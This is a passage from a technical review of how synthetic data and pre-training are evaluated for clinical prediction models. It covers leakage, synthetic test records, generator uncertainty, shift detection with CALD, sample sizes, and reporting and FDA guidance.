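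*Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* calls this augmentation leakage and requires developers to split the data by person before creating any synthetic records. The study of blood clots in cancer patients, described earlier, created its synthetic records first and then split the data.

*Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* shows how large the effect of leakage can be. It compares two ways of preparing the same social media posts about mental health for sorting into six classes. In the first, the researchers cut long posts into chunks and enlarged the rarer classes before splitting the data. In the second, they used a procedure designed to prevent leakage. The scores are macro-F1, which balances precision and recall and gives every class equal weight.

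| Model | Prepared before the split | Leakage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 |
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 |

Some of the drop came from chunks of the same post being on both sides of the split, so the table overstates the effect of enlarging the classes. The table also shows that leakage helps flexible models most. XGBoost's large lead over logistic regression almost disappeared once the researchers prevented leakage.

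A comparison between networks with and without synthetic pre-training is especially vulnerable to a leak through the generator, because only the pre-trained network learns from it. A leak would raise that network's score without changing the other's.

Other steps can also leak information from the test data. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers models for appendicitis in children, says that researchers commonly scale or select features on the whole dataset, and that published descriptions often don't show this. Korosec and colleagues filled in missing values separately for people with and without HIV, and they do not list this among the steps they carried out inside each training fold. If they did it before the split, the test participants' filled-in values depended on the diagnosis the forest had to predict, which would have raised both AUCs. The effect may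 be small, because most missing values were in saliva antibodies and the forest relied mainly on T-cell responses.

One way to look for leaks is to shuffle the outcomes among the patients and repeat the whole procedure. Without a leak, the AUC should be about 0.5. The shuffling has to come first, because the check can't detect a leak in any step before it.

### Synthetic test patients

Testing on synthetic patients is riskier still. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) measured the effect in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*. They fitted a GAN to real data, split its output into training and test records, and trained a small neural network on the training records. They then compared the network's scores on the synthetic test records and on real ones. The last column gives its scores on test records from other GANs, trained on the same real data with different random starting weights.

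| Dataset | Real test records | Synthetic, same GAN | Synthetic, other GANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (artificial shapes) | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.753 |
| Circles (artificial shapes) | 0.508 | 0.819 | 0.506 |
| Census income | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.769 |
| COVID-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.738 | 0.841 | 0.724 |

When a GAN overfits, the network learns the GAN's mistakes, and the test records contain the same mistakes, so the network's predictions seem correct. Different GANs tend to make different mistakes, which is why the last column is closer to the real scores on average. Both kinds of synthetic test were unreliable on the COVID-19 data, where they gave scores that were too low.

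Synthetic test records can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On real prostate cancer patients, logistic regression was the best of seven models, with an AUC of 0.869. On synthetic records from the same GAN, it came fourth and XGBoost came first. Testing on records from other GANs gave the same ranking as testing on real patients.

### Uncertainty about the generator

A developer who uses one synthetic dataset as if it were real also ignores how uncertain the generator is. Van Breugel and colleagues express the full uncertainty as

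p(T | D) = ∫∫ p(T | S) · p(S | θ) · p(θ | D) dS dθ

Here D is the real dataset, S is a synthetic one, θ stands for the generator's parameters, and T is the result of interest, such as a patient's predicted risk. The last factor, p(θ | D), measures how plausible each generator is, given the real patients. Using a single generator amounts to assuming that only that one is plausible.

Their remedy is to train several generators from different starting weights, train a separate network on each generator's output, and average the ensemble's predictions. If the networks' predictions for a patient vary widely, the average is uncertain.

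On six datasets, networks trained on a single synthetic dataset had an average AUC of 0.889 on real test records. An ensemble of five generators reached 0.920, and an ensemble of 20 reached 0.929, about the same as training on the real data (0.927). Training 20 networks on the same synthetic dataset reached only 0.897, so most of the gain came from using different generators.

This was an early attempt, and later theory has clarified what it can achieve. Räisä and Honkela break the expected squared error of such an ensemble, with m synthetic datasets, into

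error = (V_model + V_generator) / m + V_patients + (B_generator + B_model)² + noise

V_model is the variance from drawing a synthetic dataset and training on it, V_generator is the variance from fitting the generator, and V_patients is the variance from sampling real patients. The two B terms are systematic errors.

Only the first two terms shrink as m, the number of synthetic datasets, grows. Two datasets give 50% of the possible reduction in error and ten give 90%. If the error is 0.200 with one dataset and 0.180 with two, it should be about 0.164 with ten and can't fall below 0.160.

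For a hospital with 50 patients, V_patients, the variance due to which patients were sampled, may be the largest term, and an ensemble does not reduce it. If the sample contains no one with a rare form of the disease, every generator will leave that form out, and the networks may agree closely on a wrong prediction. The developer can roughly estimate V_patients by resampling the real patients with replacement and repeating the whole procedure on each resample, including fitting the generator.

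According to the March 2026 review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, most methods still ignore uncertainty from the generator, and researchers do not yet have a general way to account for it.

### Detecting a shift without outcomes

When a hospital starts using a network on new patients, it has their features long before their outcomes. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses those features to detect harmful shifts, those that make a PFN less accurate. The paper tests its method, CALD, on TabPFN-2.5 and a similar network, TabICL v2.

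CALD needs a group of patients with known outcomes from the original hospital, called the anchor set, and a batch of new patients without outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Record the PFN's predictions for the new patients.
2. Fine-tune the PFN's last layers for 50 steps with two goals: to predict the anchor patients correctly, and to contradict its own earlier predictions for the new patients.
3. Measure the remaining error on the anchor patients.
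4. Compare this error with those from 50 earlier runs that used batches from the original hospital, and raise an alarm if it is among the lowest 5%.

A low error is the warning sign that the new patients are very different from the anchor patients. When the two groups are similar, the network can't change its predictions for one without spoiling those for the other, so the error stays high.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets, each with a known shift. Seven were ordinary tables, and the other seven were images or text that other networks had converted into numbers. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, as it did in seven of the 14. The table shows some of the results, including those for all three medical datasets.

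| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Alarms with TabPFN | Alarms with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | +9.4 points | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 points | 92% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 points | 98% | 100% |
| Tumour tissue images | −8.9 points | 19% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 points | 71% | 71% |
| Forest cover | −83.5 points | 100% | 100% |

On six of the seven harmful shifts, CALD raised an alarm at least 99% of the time with one or both networks. The exception was heart disease, where several simpler methods did better. Those methods measure how unusual the new patients are, and many also raised alarms for almost every harmless shift. CALD had the best balance of the 16 methods between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones, but on the diabetes data it nearly always raised an alarm even though accuracy had gone up.

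Requiring that the PFN also have become less confident reduced such false alarms. With TabPFN, the average share of harmless batches that raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The improvement depends on the PFN's confidence being well calibrated.

If there is no shift, the test has at most about a 7% chance of reporting one. This guarantee requires fixed settings, but the results in the table used a learning rate chosen partly on data known to have shifted. It also assumes independent batches, and 50 batches of 128 records without overlap would take 6,400 patients, far more than a small hospital has.

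### Why a changed relation needs new outcomes

Suppose a hospital develops a network that uses a blood marker to predict which patients will deteriorate. Patients at a second hospital have the same marker values, but doctors there treat everyone with a high marker early. The network flags all patients with a high marker at both hospitals.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high marker | 200 | 200 |
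| Of these, deteriorated | 160 | 40 |
| Patients with a low marker | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, deteriorated | 40 | 40 |
| Network's accuracy | 92% | 80% |
| Flagged patients who deteriorated | 80% | 20% |

At the second hospital, the network is wrong about most of the patients it flags, but the distributions of features, predictions and confidence are the same as at the first. The joint distribution of features x and outcomes y is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), and records without outcomes contain information only about P(x), which has not changed. Any method that uses only these records will therefore raise an alarm at the second hospital exactly as often as it raises a false alarm at the first.

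The second hospital would find the problem quickly if it tracked patients' outcomes. Of 20 patients with a high marker, about four would deteriorate, rather than the 16 expected from the network's results at the first hospital.

Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this limit by experiment. They swapped the outcome labels in the new batches of ten datasets without deliberately changing the features, which lowered TabPFN's accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten, CALD flagged the swapped batches no more often than batches with no shift. It flagged them more often on the tenth, where the sampling had slightly altered the features. When they instead changed how common each outcome was, which also changes the mix of features, CALD detected the shift well on seven of the ten.

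Training a PFN on more varied tables does not remove the need for such checks. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version of TabPFN trained on synthetic tables that included gradual shifts, and every harmful shift in their benchmark remained harmful.

### A test that would support a claim about real patients

To show that synthetic pre-training helps real patients, a developer should split the data by person before doing anything else. Every later step should use only the training data in each fold: filling in missing values, scaling, fitting the generator, training the labelling model, filtering the artificial patients, and choosing when to stop training. The developer should split that training data again to make choices such as how much synthetic data to use.

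The pre-trained network should then compete with several alternatives on the same test patients, each tuned with the same effort.

| Alternative | What it would show if it did as well |
|---|---|
| The same network without pre-training, trained for as many steps in total and with a tuned penalty on large weights | Longer training or ordinary regularisation is enough |
| The same network pre-trained on real patients resampled with replacement | The generator adds nothing to repeated records |
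| The labelling model alone | The network only imitates that model |
| A PFN given the real patients | A ready-made prior works as well as a fitted one |
| Logistic regression | The task does not need a neural network |

Resampling is cheap to include, and for TabPFN it worked about as well as synthetic records in the study by Huet-Dastarac and colleagues.

These comparisons can show that pre-training helps within the development cohort. To support a claim about other patients, the developer has to freeze the network and its threshold, then test it on real patients from another site. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a review of medical simulation, calls for the same test of any model trained on augmented data, with results reported by clinically relevant subgroup.

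The test needs many more patients than most of the studies above had. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 patients with the disease, which means testing about 1,240 people if 5% of them have it. Comparing two networks takes about 470 patients for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in accuracy, if pre-training corrects the predictions for 10% of patients and makes them wrong for 5%. CovidDeep's test set had 18 patients, too few even for a useful confidence interval.

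The developer should report calibration and subgroup results at the new site as well as the AUC. They should include subgroups too small to give a reliable result, because leaving them out would hide that nobody has properly tested the network on them.

Once the network is in use, a method such as CALD can give an early warning about changes in features. Only outcomes can reveal a change in how those features relate to outcomes, and they may take a long time to arrive. The ALS network predicted three-year mortality, so its first complete results would come after three years. If doctors treat a flagged patient and prevent the deterioration, the prediction will look like a false alarm, so the hospital also has to record the treatment.

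### What developers do in practice

Few studies come close to this standard. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* (Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that generated synthetic patient records and used them for a clinical purpose. Most aimed to improve a prediction model by enlarging a dataset.

Of the 37 studies, 34 used only internal validation. Three tested a model on an independent dataset, and none tested one prospectively in routine care. Six explicitly reported results by subgroup or another measure of fairness, while 23 had no analysis by group. One study of appendicitis credited synthetic data with making external validation possible, but the reviewers classed its validation as internal only.

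Castagno and colleagues searched two medical databases up to August 2025 and left out preprints and images, so they probably missed some relevant work from computer science. They did not score studies on calibration or on whether the generator had access to test patients, so the number that would pass the full test above could be lower than three.

They also found no study that had re-evaluated a published synthetic patient dataset externally or in real-world use. The Korean colorectal cancer study, published after their search, did something close to this.

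### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask

Castagno and colleagues propose a checklist called TRUST-SD for studies that use synthetic data, to supplement TRIPOD+AI, a general reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. The checklist covers the intended use, the source data, the generation method, usefulness, privacy, fairness and regulation. They describe it as preliminary because it has not yet gone through a formal expert consensus process.

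*An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* adapts TRIPOD+AI and other guidelines to diseases with very few patients, and it gives a more specific rule. Under this rule, researchers should not claim that a model trained with synthetic data works for patients unless they have tested it on independent real cases, and they should describe a retrospective single-centre model as exploratory. By that rule, the published results of CovidDeep and MHDeep are exploratory.

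Software that diagnoses patients or predicts their outcomes may count as a medical device, depending on its purpose and the country. Castagno and colleagues explain that regulators then want evidence that its output is clinically meaningful for the patient's condition. This may include a prospective study and monitoring after the software goes on sale. Pre-training on synthetic data does not replace any of that evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also approve tools, possibly including synthetic datasets, for developing or evaluating devices, but only for a defined purpose.

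The more detailed American guidance, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a non-binding draft published in January 2025. It covers the whole life cycle of AI devices, including how companies manage data and limit bias. It was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026), and the FDA has put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" of planned guidance.

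The FDA's final guidance on updating AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a company describe in advance what it plans to change and how it will test the changes, then make them without a new application each time. This could matter for pre-trained networks that a company intends to fine-tune again as data from new patients comes in.
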